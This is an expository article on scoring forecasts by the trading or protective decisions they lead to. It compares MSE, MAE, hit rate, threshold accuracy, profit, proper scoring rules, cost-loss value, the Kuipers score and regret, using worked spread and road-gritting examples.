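# Scoring Forecasts by the Decisions They Lead To: Direction, Trade Thresholds and Profit

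## Why the most accurate forecast can earn the least

Point forecasts, which predict a single number such as tomorrow's price, are usually judged by their average distance from the actual outcomes. But a forecast matters to a trader only through the action it leads to. A trader who expects a price to rise buys now and sells later, one who expects a fall does the reverse, and one who expects a move too small to cover the cost of trading does nothing. A forecast can therefore be close to the outcome and still lead to the wrong action.

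Such a trader usually cares about the spread, which is the difference between two prices. It may be tomorrow's price minus today's, or the price in one market minus the price of the same good in another. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) gives an example of the second kind. For each hour of the next day, the owner of a wind turbine has to decide whether to sell its output in the day-ahead auction or hold it for the intraday market, where trading runs until shortly before delivery. Waiting gains the owner the intraday price minus the day-ahead price, so the decision depends on whether that spread will be positive or negative.

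Many traders pay a trading cost, c, for each unit of a complete trade (buying and later selling, or the reverse). A spread smaller than c is not worth trading, even for someone who is certain of its direction.

### Five days and three forecasters

Suppose the spread over five days turns out to be +3, −1, +6, −4 and +1, and a complete trade costs 2. A trader buys one unit when the forecast is above 2, sells one unit when it is below −2, and otherwise stays out. The range from −2 to +2 is the no-trade band. Three forecasters, A, B and C, make the following forecasts.

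| Day | Spread | Best action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | buy | +1 | +7 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | nothing | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +6 | buy | +1.5 | +10 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | sell | −1.5 | −8 | −4 |
| 5 | +1 | nothing | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The two standard measures of distance are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). With forecasts x and outcomes y over n days,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y_i|.$$

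Researchers often report the square root of the MSE, the RMSE, which is in the same units as the price and ranks forecasters in the same order as the MSE. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) still describes RMSE and MAE as the two most popular point error measures. Businesses have tended to prefer percentage errors, but these make little sense for a spread, which can be zero or negative.

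Three other measures score the decisions a forecast would have led to. The hit rate is the share of forecasts with the right sign. (In meteorology, the term means the share of actual events that were forecast.) Threshold accuracy is the share of days on which the forecast and the outcome fall in the same class: above 2, below −2, or in between. Profit is the money the trades made. Buying earns the spread minus 2, selling earns the spread with its sign reversed, minus 2, and staying out earns nothing.

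C's row can be worked out by hand. C is exactly right on four days and off by 9 on day 3, so the MSE is 81/5 = 16.2 and the MAE is 9/5 = 1.8. It gets four of the five signs and four of the five classes right, so the hit rate and the threshold accuracy are both 80%. The trader following C buys on day 1 and makes 3 − 2 = 1, sells on day 3 when the spread is +6 and loses 6 + 2 = 8, and sells on day 4 and makes 4 − 2 = 2. The total is 1 − 8 + 2 = −5.

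| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Hit rate | Threshold accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 1.8 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 11.2 | 3.2 | 60% | 100% | 7 |
| C | 16.2 | 1.8 | 80% | 80% | −5 |

No two columns rank the three forecasters in the same order. MSE ranks them A, B, C; MAE ties A and C ahead of B; hit rate ranks them A, C, B; threshold accuracy ranks them B, C, A; and profit ranks them B, A, C. C ties with A for the lowest MAE but earns the least. A has the lowest MSE and never gets a direction wrong, yet it earns nothing because all its forecasts fall inside the no-trade band, so the trader never trades. B has the highest MAE and the lowest hit rate, but a trader following it earns 7, the most possible. B overshoots by 4 on each of the three days when a trade would pay, and it gets the sign wrong only on the other two, when no trade would have covered its cost.

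C's forecast on day 3 shows most clearly that MSE and MAE ignore the trade a forecast leads to. If C had forecast +15 instead of −3, the miss would still have been 9, and MSE and MAE would be the same. But the trader would have bought rather than sold, and would have made 7 over the five days instead of losing 5. An error of a given size can cost a lot or nothing, depending on which side of the outcome it falls and whether it moves the forecast across the edge of the band.

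Whether direction is the right thing to score depends on what it costs to act on a forecast. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a case study for teachers of economics, uses a deliberately extreme example to show why direction matters. A variable rises by 0.5 in every period. One set of forecasts has it falling by 0.5 each time, a squared error of 1, and another has it rising by 100.5, a squared error of 10,000. Only the second set would put an investor on the right side of the market, and because trading is free in the example, that investor profits. With the cost of 2 from above, an investor who follows the second set buys every period and loses 1.5 each time. The first set's forecasts fall inside the no-trade band, so an investor who follows them doesn't trade and loses nothing.

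### Consistency, quality and value

Weather forecasters faced the same problem, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how well it matches what happened. Value is the benefit, in money or otherwise, that somebody gets by using it to make a decision.

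MSE, MAE, the hit rate and threshold accuracy each measure a different aspect of a forecast's quality, while profit measures its value. A forecast can be high in quality and low in value, or the reverse, and the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives an example of each. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is of high quality but nearly worthless, since it changes nobody's plans. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, but may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. A's forecasts are like the Sahara forecast, at least for a trader who pays 2 per trade, and B's are like the thunderstorm forecast.

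A forecast's value depends on who uses it, which is presumably what Murphy meant by the remark that Palmer and Richardson (2014) put at the head of *Decisions, decisions…!*: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." If a trader with no trading costs used the same fifteen forecasts, the no-trade band would shrink to nothing, the trader would act every day, and the profits would be 15 for A, 11 for B and 3 for C. A would then earn the maximum possible, with the same forecasts and spreads as before. B gets three of the five signs right and C gets four, but B still earns far more because C's one wrong sign falls on the day of the largest spread. Maciejowska and colleagues describe the same effect in the wind-turbine problem, where studies of the German and Polish markets found that predicting the sign of the spread correctly more often did not necessarily earn more money.

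Murphy noted that the relationship between forecast quality and value is inherently nonlinear. Unless quality is treated as having several aspects, the relationship may not even be monotonic, meaning that value can fall as quality rises. In the example, going from C to A cuts the MSE by almost two-thirds and raises profit from −5 to 0, while going from A to B nearly doubles the MSE and raises profit again. A single measure of quality such as MSE therefore cannot track value through both changes.

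In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out that consistency is the only kind of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control and that others can hardly verify it. For that reason, they leave it out of their study of Oklahoma City temperatures. Consistency can still affect profit. If A privately expected a spread of +6 on day 3 but wrote down +1.5 to avoid an embarrassing miss, A's caution lost the trader a profit of 4, and no one could tell from the table. What a forecaster has reason to write down depends on how forecasts are scored.

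### What each measure asks a forecaster to report

There are several reasonable ways to reduce an uncertain quantity to a single number. Suppose that tomorrow's spread could be −4, −1, +1, +3 or +26, all equally likely. (Electricity prices do jump like this now and then; Maciejowska and colleagues mention spikes of up to two orders of magnitude.) The median is +1 and the mean is 25/5 = +5. With a trading cost of 2, a trader would buy if the forecast were the mean but stay out if it were the median.

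A forecaster who wants the lowest possible MAE should report the median. Raising the forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further, by the same amount, from every outcome below. This lowers the MAE as long as more outcomes lie above the forecast than below it, so the MAE stops falling at the median. The distance to the +26 doesn't matter, so if it were +260, the median would still be +1.

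With squared error, the gain from moving a step closer to an outcome is proportional to how far away that outcome is, so one distant outcome can outweigh several near ones. The best forecast is therefore the mean, where the distances to the outcomes above and below add up to the same total. Here the mean is +5. The four outcomes below it are 9, 6, 4 and 2 away, which makes 21, and the one outcome above it is also 21 away. Reporting +1 gives an expected absolute error of 6.8, against 8.4 for +5, but its expected squared error is 131.6, against 115.6 for +5.

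A skilled forecaster who reports the mean can lose to an ignorant one on MAE, because the median minimizes expected MAE. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a highly volatile asset, most of them small and a few very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", always said 0.05. The statistician won on MSE, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist narrowly won on MAE, 0.96 to 0.97, despite having no information. In that process the median is less than half the mean, and reporting it instead lowers the statistician's MAE to 0.86.

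Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance which score will be used, or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean, and using a score that matches it. A scoring function is consistent for a feature if reporting that feature gives the forecaster the best expected score. Murphy uses "consistency" in a different sense, but the two are related because a matching score gives the forecaster no reason to report anything but an honest mean or median.

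In electricity price forecasting, researchers disagree about whether to forecast the mean or the median. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) uses RMSE as its main measure, on the ground that market participants usually care about the mean. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of the field, recommends linear measures such as MAE, on the ground that profits and costs in most trading applications depend linearly on prices and on forecasting errors. Profits do depend linearly on prices, but that seems to be a reason to forecast the mean. If a trader's gain from buying one unit is the spread minus a fixed cost, the average gain is the mean spread minus that cost, whatever the median is. For the kind of trader described here, profits do not depend linearly on forecasting errors. B's errors of 4 cost nothing, and C's error of 9 cost either 12 or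 nothing, depending on its sign. Maciejowska and colleagues advise reporting both measures, because researchers usually fit regression models by minimising squared errors and often train neural networks on absolute errors, so either measure alone can favour the model built to minimise it.

Five invented days can show that these measures may disagree, but not how often or by how much they do in real markets. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, found only very weak relationships between error measures and profit. In recent work on electricity, *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation in data from the European exchange EPEX, while *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) found a clear one in daily battery trading. Why do the results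 of such studies differ? If the user wants profit, how does one turn a trade's payoff into a score for the forecast behind it, and how does that score relate to squared error? What should a trader do when the likelier direction and the larger expected gain point to different actions? How many correct calls does it take to rule out luck, and can anyone predict which trades will cover their cost? What does a forecaster give up by being scored only on decisions, and which score suits a given purpose?

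## How a payoff is turned into a score

In the five-day example, profit depended on the trading rule as well as on the forecasts, so profit can serve as a score only once the rule is fixed. The economists Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the person making the decision. Statisticians have a general method for this, which fixes the rule by assuming that the user takes whichever action would be best if the forecast were right.

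The method starts from a forecast distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability. Suppose a road authority decides each winter evening whether to grit a road. Gritting costs 1, and ice on an ungritted road costs 8 in accidents and delays. The forecast gives a 30% chance of ice.

1. List the actions. The authority can grit or not grit.
2. Write down the payoff of each action for each outcome. Gritting pays −1 whether or not ice forms. Not gritting pays −8 if ice forms and 0 if it doesn't.
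3. Find the action with the highest expected payoff, taking the forecast at its word. Not gritting has an expected payoff of 0.3 × (−8) = −2.4 and gritting has −1, so the authority grits.
4. When the outcome is known, score the forecast by the payoff of that action. Here the score is −1.

The result is a decision-based score. Statisticians call the action found in step 3 the Bayes act, and Gneiting notes that a Bayes act exists in most practical problems and is often unique. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, showed that this procedure works for almost any decision problem.

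### Why an honest forecast scores best

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster can expect to do no better than by reporting honest beliefs. Every score built by the recipe has this property, and the proof takes one line. Write G(a, y) for the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, and a_P for the action that is best under the distribution P. The score of a forecast P is then S(P, y) = G(a_P, y). Suppose a forecaster believes P but is thinking of reporting some other distribution, Q. Taking expectations under P, which is what the forecaster believes,

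$$\mathbb{E}_P[S(Q,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_P[G(a_Q,Y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[G(a_P,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_P[S(P,Y)].$$

The inequality holds because a_P is by definition the action with the highest expected payoff under P, so the expected payoff of a_Q can't be higher. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the same argument with losses in place of payoffs. In the road example, a forecaster who believes the chance of ice is 30% but reports 5% leads the authority not to grit, and expects a score of −2.4 instead of the −1 expected from reporting 30%.

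The proof relies on the user taking the action that is best if the forecast is right. Many trading rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a trade costs 2, but a cautious trader buys only when the forecast is above 4. A forecaster who expects a spread of +3 and reports it scores 0, because the trader stays out. By reporting +5 instead, the forecaster gets the trader to buy and expects to score 3 − 2 = 1. Profit under that rule is therefore not a proper score, and the most profitable forecaster may be the one who exaggerates by the right amount.

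Decision-based scores are usually not strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest report has a better expected score than any other report, but under a decision-based score many reports can tie with it. The authority grits at both 30% and 90%, so each forecast scores −1 whether or not ice forms, and no amount of data will separate them.

The most familiar score of this sort is the misclassification rate, the share of wrong yes/no calls when a probability above one half counts as a yes. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* that it is proper, despite claims to the contrary on blogs, but not strictly proper. They contrast it with the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), which is improper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7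 = 0.42, but reporting 100% would lower the expected penalty to 0.3. The recipe makes this score proper by treating the report as the action and scoring each forecaster as if they had made the report with the lowest expected penalty under their forecast. The 70% forecaster then gets the score of a 100% forecast, and the resulting score is the misclassification rate.

A user may also be indifferent between two actions. At a 12.5% chance of ice, gritting and not gritting both cost the authority 1 on average, so the score needs a rule for which action the authority takes. Dawid and Musio pick one of the tied actions. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that the choice can change particular scores but not the score's basic properties.

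The recipe also works in reverse. *Proper Calibeating* restates a result, going back to the statistician Leonard Savage, that a score is proper if and only if it is the decision-based score of some decision problem. Given any proper score, the "decision" can be which distribution to report, with the score as the payoff. Since the score is proper, the best decision is to report one's own beliefs, and the recipe gives back the original score. So every proper score rewards good decisions in some problem, though possibly one that nobody faces. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) recommends starting from a decision that matters in the field, such as how to allocate a resource, since the recipe then guarantees a proper score.

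### Protecting against a loss

The road authority's problem is an example of the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the early twentieth century. An action costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise follow if some event occurred. If the event has probability q, acting costs C for certain and not acting costs qL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$q>\frac{C}{L}.$$

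This is the user's probability cutoff. For the road authority it is 1/8, or 12.5%. A neighbouring authority with a quieter road, where ice costs only 2, has a cutoff of 50%. Both can use the same forecast. On a night with a 30% chance of ice, the first should grit and the second shouldn't. A forecaster who only said "ice" or "no ice" would have to choose a cutoff for them.

Real cutoffs are often low. David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) collects several estimates in *Predictability and economic value*: 0.03 for farmers drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loads, and 0.125 for winter road gritting. Such users should usually act even when the event is unlikely.

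When protection is only partial, or the cost of acting depends on whether the event occurs, the cutoff depends on X, the amount the user wastes by acting when the event doesn't occur, and Z, the amount the user saves by acting when it does. Acting is worthwhile when qZ > (1 − q)X, so the cutoff is X/(X + Z). In the simple model, X = C and Z = L − C, which gives C/L again. Richardson derives this general form and shows that it covers every choice between two actions when there are two possible outcomes.

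To compare forecasts, meteorologists often use relative economic value. It is the saving from using the forecast, as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{none}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{none}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

The E's are average expenses. E_none is the average expense for a user who knows how often the event occurs but has no forecast. That user either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. V is 1 for a perfect forecast and negative for a forecast that is worse to follow than to ignore.

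Suppose that over 100 nights a forecaster issues plain warnings with the following results.

| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 10 |
| No warning | 5 | 70 |

Without a forecast, the authority would grit every night at a cost of 100, because never gritting would cost 20 × 8 = 160. With perfect forecasts, it would grit only on the 20 icy nights and pay 20. If it follows the warnings, it grits on 25 nights and misses 5 icy ones, which costs 25 + 5 × 8 = 65. The relative value is (100 − 65)/(100 − 20) = 0.44. The same warnings are worth very different amounts to other users who also pay 1 for protection.

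| Loss L | Cutoff C/L | No forecast | Following the warnings | Perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 100 | 125 | 20 | −0.31 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 100 | 65 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 35 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 25 | 31.25 | 20 | −1.25 |

Ice forms on 15 of the 25 nights with a warning (60%) and on 5 of the 75 nights without one (6.7%). Users with a cutoff between these two rates do best to buy protection only after a warning. For users with a cutoff below 6.7%, protection is worth buying every night, and for those with a cutoff above 60%, it is never worth buying. Users in the last two groups lose money if they follow the warnings literally, but they could avoid the loss by treating a warning as a 60% chance of ice and no warning as a 6.7% chance.

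Richardson found the same pattern in ECMWF's single yes/no forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, made five days ahead, for the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those above 0.6 or below 0.2 got none. ECMWF's probability forecasts for the same event were more valuable to every user, if each applied their own cutoff, and were useful to a much wider range of users.

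### The Kuipers score

Calculating relative value requires C and L, which the person evaluating the forecasts may not know. The Kuipers score can be calculated from the counts alone. It is H, the share of events that were forecast (the hit rate in the meteorologists' sense), minus F, the share of non-events that were wrongly forecast as events. For the ice warnings, H = 15/20 = 0.75 and F = 10/80 = 0.125, so the score is 0.625. A forecaster who always warns has H = F = 1 and one who never warns has H = F = 0, so both score 0.

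That 0.625 is also the relative value, before rounding, for the user with a cutoff of 20%, which happens to be how often ice forms. This is true in general. Let o be the frequency of the event and take a user whose cutoff equals it, so that C = oL. Compared with never protecting, each event caught saves L − C = L(1 − o), and each false alarm wastes C = oL. The average saving per night is

$$oH\cdot L(1-o)-(1-o)F\cdot oL=oL(1-o)(H-F).$$

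A perfect forecast has H = 1 and F = 0 and saves oL(1 − o). Dividing the actual forecast's saving by this amount gives V = H − F. Richardson notes that H − F is also the most value any user can get from the forecast.

Granger and Pesaran (2000), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, brought this link between economic value and the Kuipers score into economics. They used the same problem of two states and two actions, and connected the score to the market-timing tests used in finance, which check whether an investor tends to be in the market when prices rise and out of it when they fall. If the event is a rise, H is the share of rises for which the investor was in the market, F is the share of falls for which the investor was in the market, and the Kuipers score measures how well the investor tells rises from falls.

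The Kuipers score equals the relative value only for a user whose cutoff matches the event's frequency. For everyone else it is an upper limit. The road authority has a relative value of 0.44 from forecasts with a Kuipers score of 0.625, and the user with a 5% cutoff would do better to ignore them. The gap between the score and a user's relative value can be wide for rare events. For rainfall of more than 20 mm in a day, which occurred about 2% of the time, Richardson found a maximum value of around 0.6 for ECMWF's probability forecasts, but nearly all the value went to users with low cost-loss ratios.

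The link also fails when the stakes vary. Richardson's formula assumes that the consequences of each action stay the same over time. An icy night always costs the road authority 8, but a trader who buys before a rise may make 1 or 26. In the five-day example with free trading, forecaster C has a Kuipers score of 0.67 for predicting rises, because it predicted two of the three and raised no false alarm. B also predicted two of the three, but it forecast a rise on one of the two days when the spread was negative, so it scores 0.17. Yet B earned 11 and C only 3. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, therefore recommend scoring directional forecasts with a loss function that depends on both the sign and the size of the actual movement. They credit this function to Granger, Pesaran and the economist Spyros Skouras.

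### Buying, selling or waiting

For a spread of y, the trader in the five-day example earns y − c by buying one unit, −y − c by selling one and 0 by waiting. A risk-neutral trader cares only about the average profit. If the forecast distribution has mean μ, the expected profits are

$$\text{buy: }\mu-c,\qquad \text{sell: }-\mu-c,\qquad \text{wait: }0.$$

Buying beats waiting when μ > c, and selling beats waiting when μ < −c. These conditions can't both hold, so the trader buys in the first case, sells in the second and otherwise waits. The no-trade band is the range from −c to c. The decision depends only on the mean of the distribution, because the profit from each action is linear in the spread.

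In the earlier distribution, spreads of −4, −1, +1, +3 and +26 are equally likely. The mean is +5, so if the cost is 2, the trader buys and expects to make 3. The possible profits are −6, −3, −1, +1 and +24. Buying is still the right decision, even though the trader will probably lose money.

Following the recipe, the score of a forecast with mean x is the profit it leads to:

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}y-c & \text{if } x>c,\\ 0 & \text{if } -c\le x\le c,\\ -y-c & \text{if } x<-c.\end{cases}$$

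A point forecast can take the place of x if the forecaster intends it as a mean. The score is then consistent for the mean, as squared error is, so a forecaster should report the same number under either score. Squared error penalizes every departure from the mean, but this score penalizes only those that cross an edge of the band. In the example, reporting +3 or +300 gives the same expected profit as reporting the mean, +5, but reporting the median, +1, lowers expected profit by 3.

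The band can be asymmetrical. If selling first costs more than buying first, because the trader has to borrow what is sold, the lower edge moves further from zero. There may be no band for the owner of the wind turbine, who has to sell the power in one market or the other. If selling costs the same in both, the owner should wait for the intraday market whenever the expected spread is positive.

The band also changes once the trader holds a position. Suppose the trader pays half of the cost of 2 on opening a trade and half on closing it. A trader who bought yesterday has paid the first half and will pay the second whether the trade ends today or tomorrow, so holding for one more day is worthwhile if the forecast mean is above 0. A trader with no position would need a mean above 2 to buy. The trader who bought should close the trade if the mean is between −2 and 0, and switch to selling if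 it is below −2. The profit from Tuesday's forecast therefore depends on what Monday's forecast led the trader to do, and two forecasters can be compared day by day only if they start each day from the same position.

### Regret

Profit depends on market conditions as well as on the forecast, and nobody can earn much in a week of tiny spreads. Regret allows for this by comparing the trader who followed the forecast with one who knew the outcome in advance. The second trader would have earned the size of the spread minus c whenever that was positive, and nothing otherwise. Regret is the second trader's profit minus the first's.

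| Outcome | Regret if the trader bought | Regret if the trader waited | Regret if the trader sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| y above c | 0 | y − c | 2y |
| y between −c and c | c − y | 0 | c + y |
| y below −c | −2y | −y − c | 0 |

The regrets in the last row are all positive or zero because y is negative there. Trading in the wrong direction when the spread exceeds the cost has a regret of twice the spread. The trading cost cancels out because a trader who knew the outcome would also have paid it. C's sale on day 3, when the spread was +6, has a regret of 12. The most anyone could have earned over the five days was 7, so the total regrets are 7 for A, 0 for B and 12 for C.

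Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, observe that scoring by payoff and scoring by regret, the shortfall from the best possible profit, rank forecasters the same way. The best possible profit depends on the outcome and not on the forecast, so subtracting it shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount. Regret has the practical advantage that zero means a perfect decision. It is also linked to older measures, since squared error is an average of such regrets over all possible thresholds.

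Some regret is unavoidable. With the five equally likely spreads above, a trader who knew the outcome in advance would earn 2, 0, 0, 1 and 24, an average of 5.4. A trader who knew only the true distribution would do best by buying, with an expected profit of 3, so even an ideal forecaster has an expected regret of 2.4. High regret may mean a bad forecast or a market that is hard to predict, and only a comparison with other forecasts for the same days can separate the two.

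### Taxes, caution and the size of the trade

The mean is enough only while the profit from each action is a straight-line function of the spread, and a tax can change that. Ehm and colleagues consider an investor who pays tax on gains but can't fully deduct losses. If the tax takes half of every gain and losses are not deductible at all, the five spreads above and a cost of 2 give after-tax profits from buying of −6, −3, −1, +0.5 and +12, and the average falls from 3 to 0.5. At a cost of 3 the after-tax average is −0.3, so the trader should stay out even though the mean spread of +5 is well above the cost. The trader should buy only if the cost is below 2.625. This threshold is an expectile, a relative of the mean that gives different weights to the distances above and below it. A forecaster scored on this trader's profits should report this expectile instead of the mean.

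Risk aversion has a similar effect. In the cost-loss model, a user who can't afford a large loss will pay for protection at a probability below C/L. Richardson shows this by replacing each expense with its utility, a number for how good or bad the user finds it. If the road authority minds an expense of 8 sixty-four times as much as an expense of 1, its cutoff falls from 12.5% to 1/64, about 1.6%. For the trader, risk aversion raises the cutoff, because trading is riskier than waiting.

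A simple way to put this into the payoff is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the amount gained or lost as the price moves. For a position of w units, negative if the trader sells, the payoff becomes

$$G(w,y)=wy-c|w|-k\,w^2y^2,$$

where k measures the dislike of risk. (This is crude, since it penalises a windfall as much as a loss of the same size.) Write m for the expected value of y². A trader who can buy only one whole unit should now do so only if μ > c + km, so the no-trade band is wider, and more so when the spread is more uncertain. For the five spreads m is 140.6. With k = 0.05 the mean would have to exceed 2 + 7.03 = 9.03, and the trader doesn't buy.

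If the trader can choose the size of the position, the band shrinks back. For μ above c the best size is

$$w^*=\frac{\mu-c}{2km},$$

which is positive however small the gap between μ and c. In the example it comes to 3/14.06, or about 0.21 units. The penalty grows with the square of the position while the expected profit grows only in proportion to it, so for a small enough position the profit wins. Aversion to risk then changes how much the trader buys, but not whether to buy at all. The trading cost still keeps a trader with a mean between −c and c out of the market.

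When the position size can vary, the score can distinguish between more forecasts. Reports of +3 and +5 tie for the trader with one unit, but here they usually lead to different positions and so to different scores. The forecast's uncertainty also affects the score, since understating it leads the trader to take too large a position. Some ties remain, because any two distributions with the same best size score the same. If the trader has a limit of 0.1 units, all the forecasts that call for more than that tie again.

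The recipe fails if the trader has neither a limit nor an aversion to risk. A risk-neutral trader with μ above c expects to earn more with every extra unit, so no size is best and step 3 has no answer. Brehmer and Gneiting give a statistical example of the same failure. If the penalty is the squared error divided by the forecaster's claimed variance, the forecaster can always reduce the expected penalty by claiming a larger variance, so no report is best.

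Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, gives a much fuller version of the trader's problem. The trader chooses a position to maximise a forecast objective minus trading costs, which include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the trade's effect on the price. The costs apply to the change from the previous position, and the trader faces limits on borrowing, turnover and the size of holdings. The score is the utility after costs, with its sign reversed. Wright also defines regret, but measures it against a benchmark rule that obeys the same limits, which is a fairer comparison than a trader who knows the future.

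Wright credits Pesaran and Skouras (2002), among others, with the argument that a forecast's score should reflect its user's own losses, but objects that this literature typically assumes that forecasts turn into actions without friction. This objection seems too strong for Granger and Pesaran, whose 2000 paper discusses when investors could exploit predictable share prices despite transaction costs. More specifically, Wright argues that overconfident forecasts lead to large positions and frequent trading, where costs and limits do the most damage. Wright proposes adjusting the forecast probabilities to match observed frequencies, giving most weight to the errors that affect decisions most.

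In a test on stock index futures, the adjustment cut the average decision loss by more than 30%, and a limit was binding 5.1% of the time, down from 16.0%. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability, improved from −3.62 to −2.29. Both ratios are negative, so the strategy lost money with or without the adjustment. This makes the result hard to interpret, because trading less on losing forecasts reduces losses even if the forecasts are no better.

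A score that includes risk aversion needs a value for it, and that value differs between users. Sirichand and Hall (2015) studied an investor dividing money between long and short Treasury bills over horizons of up to two years, and found that the evidence for predictable returns depended on how the forecasts were evaluated. Instead of committing to a single value, Barendse and Patton (2022), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that compare two forecasts by the average utility they produce across a range of levels of risk aversion.

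## When direction, probability and expected gain disagree

A trader thinking of buying a spread might ask whether a rise is more likely than a fall, whether the expected change is positive, whether the spread is likely to exceed the trading cost, or whether the expected spread exceeds the cost. The answers to these similar questions can differ because they depend on different features of the forecast distribution.

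| Question | Answer is yes when |
|---|---|
| Is a rise more likely than a fall? | the median is above 0 |
| Is the expected change positive? | the mean is above 0 |
| Is the spread more likely than not to exceed c? | the median is above c |
| Does the expected spread exceed c? | the mean is above c |

The size of a rare large outcome, such as the +26 in the earlier example, affects the mean but not the median. If the spread is often exactly zero, the median can be zero even though a rise is more likely than a fall. A risk-neutral trader deciding whether to buy needs to know only whether the mean is above c. The other three questions matter only when they happen to have the same answer as that one.

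### Two spreads with a cost of 1

Suppose a complete trade costs 1 and a spread, called the rare jump, is +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7. The spread's mean is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. After costs, a buyer makes 9 on 30% of trades and loses 3 on the other 70%, for an average gain of 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 per trade.

Another spread, the rare crash, is +2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. After a cost of 1 per trade, a buyer makes 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 11 with probability 0.2, an average loss of 1.4.

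| | Rare jump | Rare crash |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Chance that the spread exceeds 1 | 30% | 80% |
| Average profit from buying | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Average profit from selling | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Best action | buy | wait |

The hit rate and threshold accuracy are both higher here for the less profitable forecasts. For the rare jump, a forecaster who always says −2 gets the sign and the class right 70% of the time, but a trader who follows those forecasts loses an average of 2.6 per trade. A forecaster who reports the mean, +1.6, is right on both counts only 30% of the time but earns the trader an average of 0.6. For the rare crash, a forecaster who reports the mean, −0.4, leads the trader not to trade, which is the best decision available. That forecaster's threshold accuracy is zero, because the spread never lands inside the no-trade band.

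The probability of a rise becomes useful once the trader knows the loss from a wrong call (X) and the gain from a right one (Z). By the cutoff formula X/(X + Z) from the cost-loss model, buying the rare jump is worthwhile if the chance of a rise is above 3/(3 + 9) = 25%. For the rare crash the cutoff is 11/(11 + 1), or about 92%. The trader should therefore buy the rare jump at a 30% chance of a rise, but not the rare crash at an 80% chance. Selling the rare crash is worthwhile only if the chance of a rise is below 75%, so between 75% and 92% the trader should stay out.

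There is a limit to how far apart the mean μ and the median m can be. They differ by at most one standard deviation, σ:

$$|\mu-m|=|\mathbb{E}[Y-m]|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|Y-m|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|Y-\mu|\;\le\;\sigma.$$

The middle inequality holds because the median minimises the expected absolute error, and the last holds because an average absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation. So the mean and the median can have opposite signs only if the mean is within one standard deviation of zero. Over a day or a month, the standard deviation of a price change is usually several times its mean, so this condition is usually met and the bound seldom rules out opposite signs.

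Traders have long known about this problem. Taleb (2019), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a manager who asks a trader whether the market will go up or down. The trader answers "up", and the manager is angry to find that the trader's positions will make money if the market falls. The trader sees no contradiction, because a rise is more likely but a fall could be very large. The same thing happens in the rare crash example if the trading cost is lowered to 0.1. Selling would then earn 0.3 per trade on average, although the price rises four times out of five.

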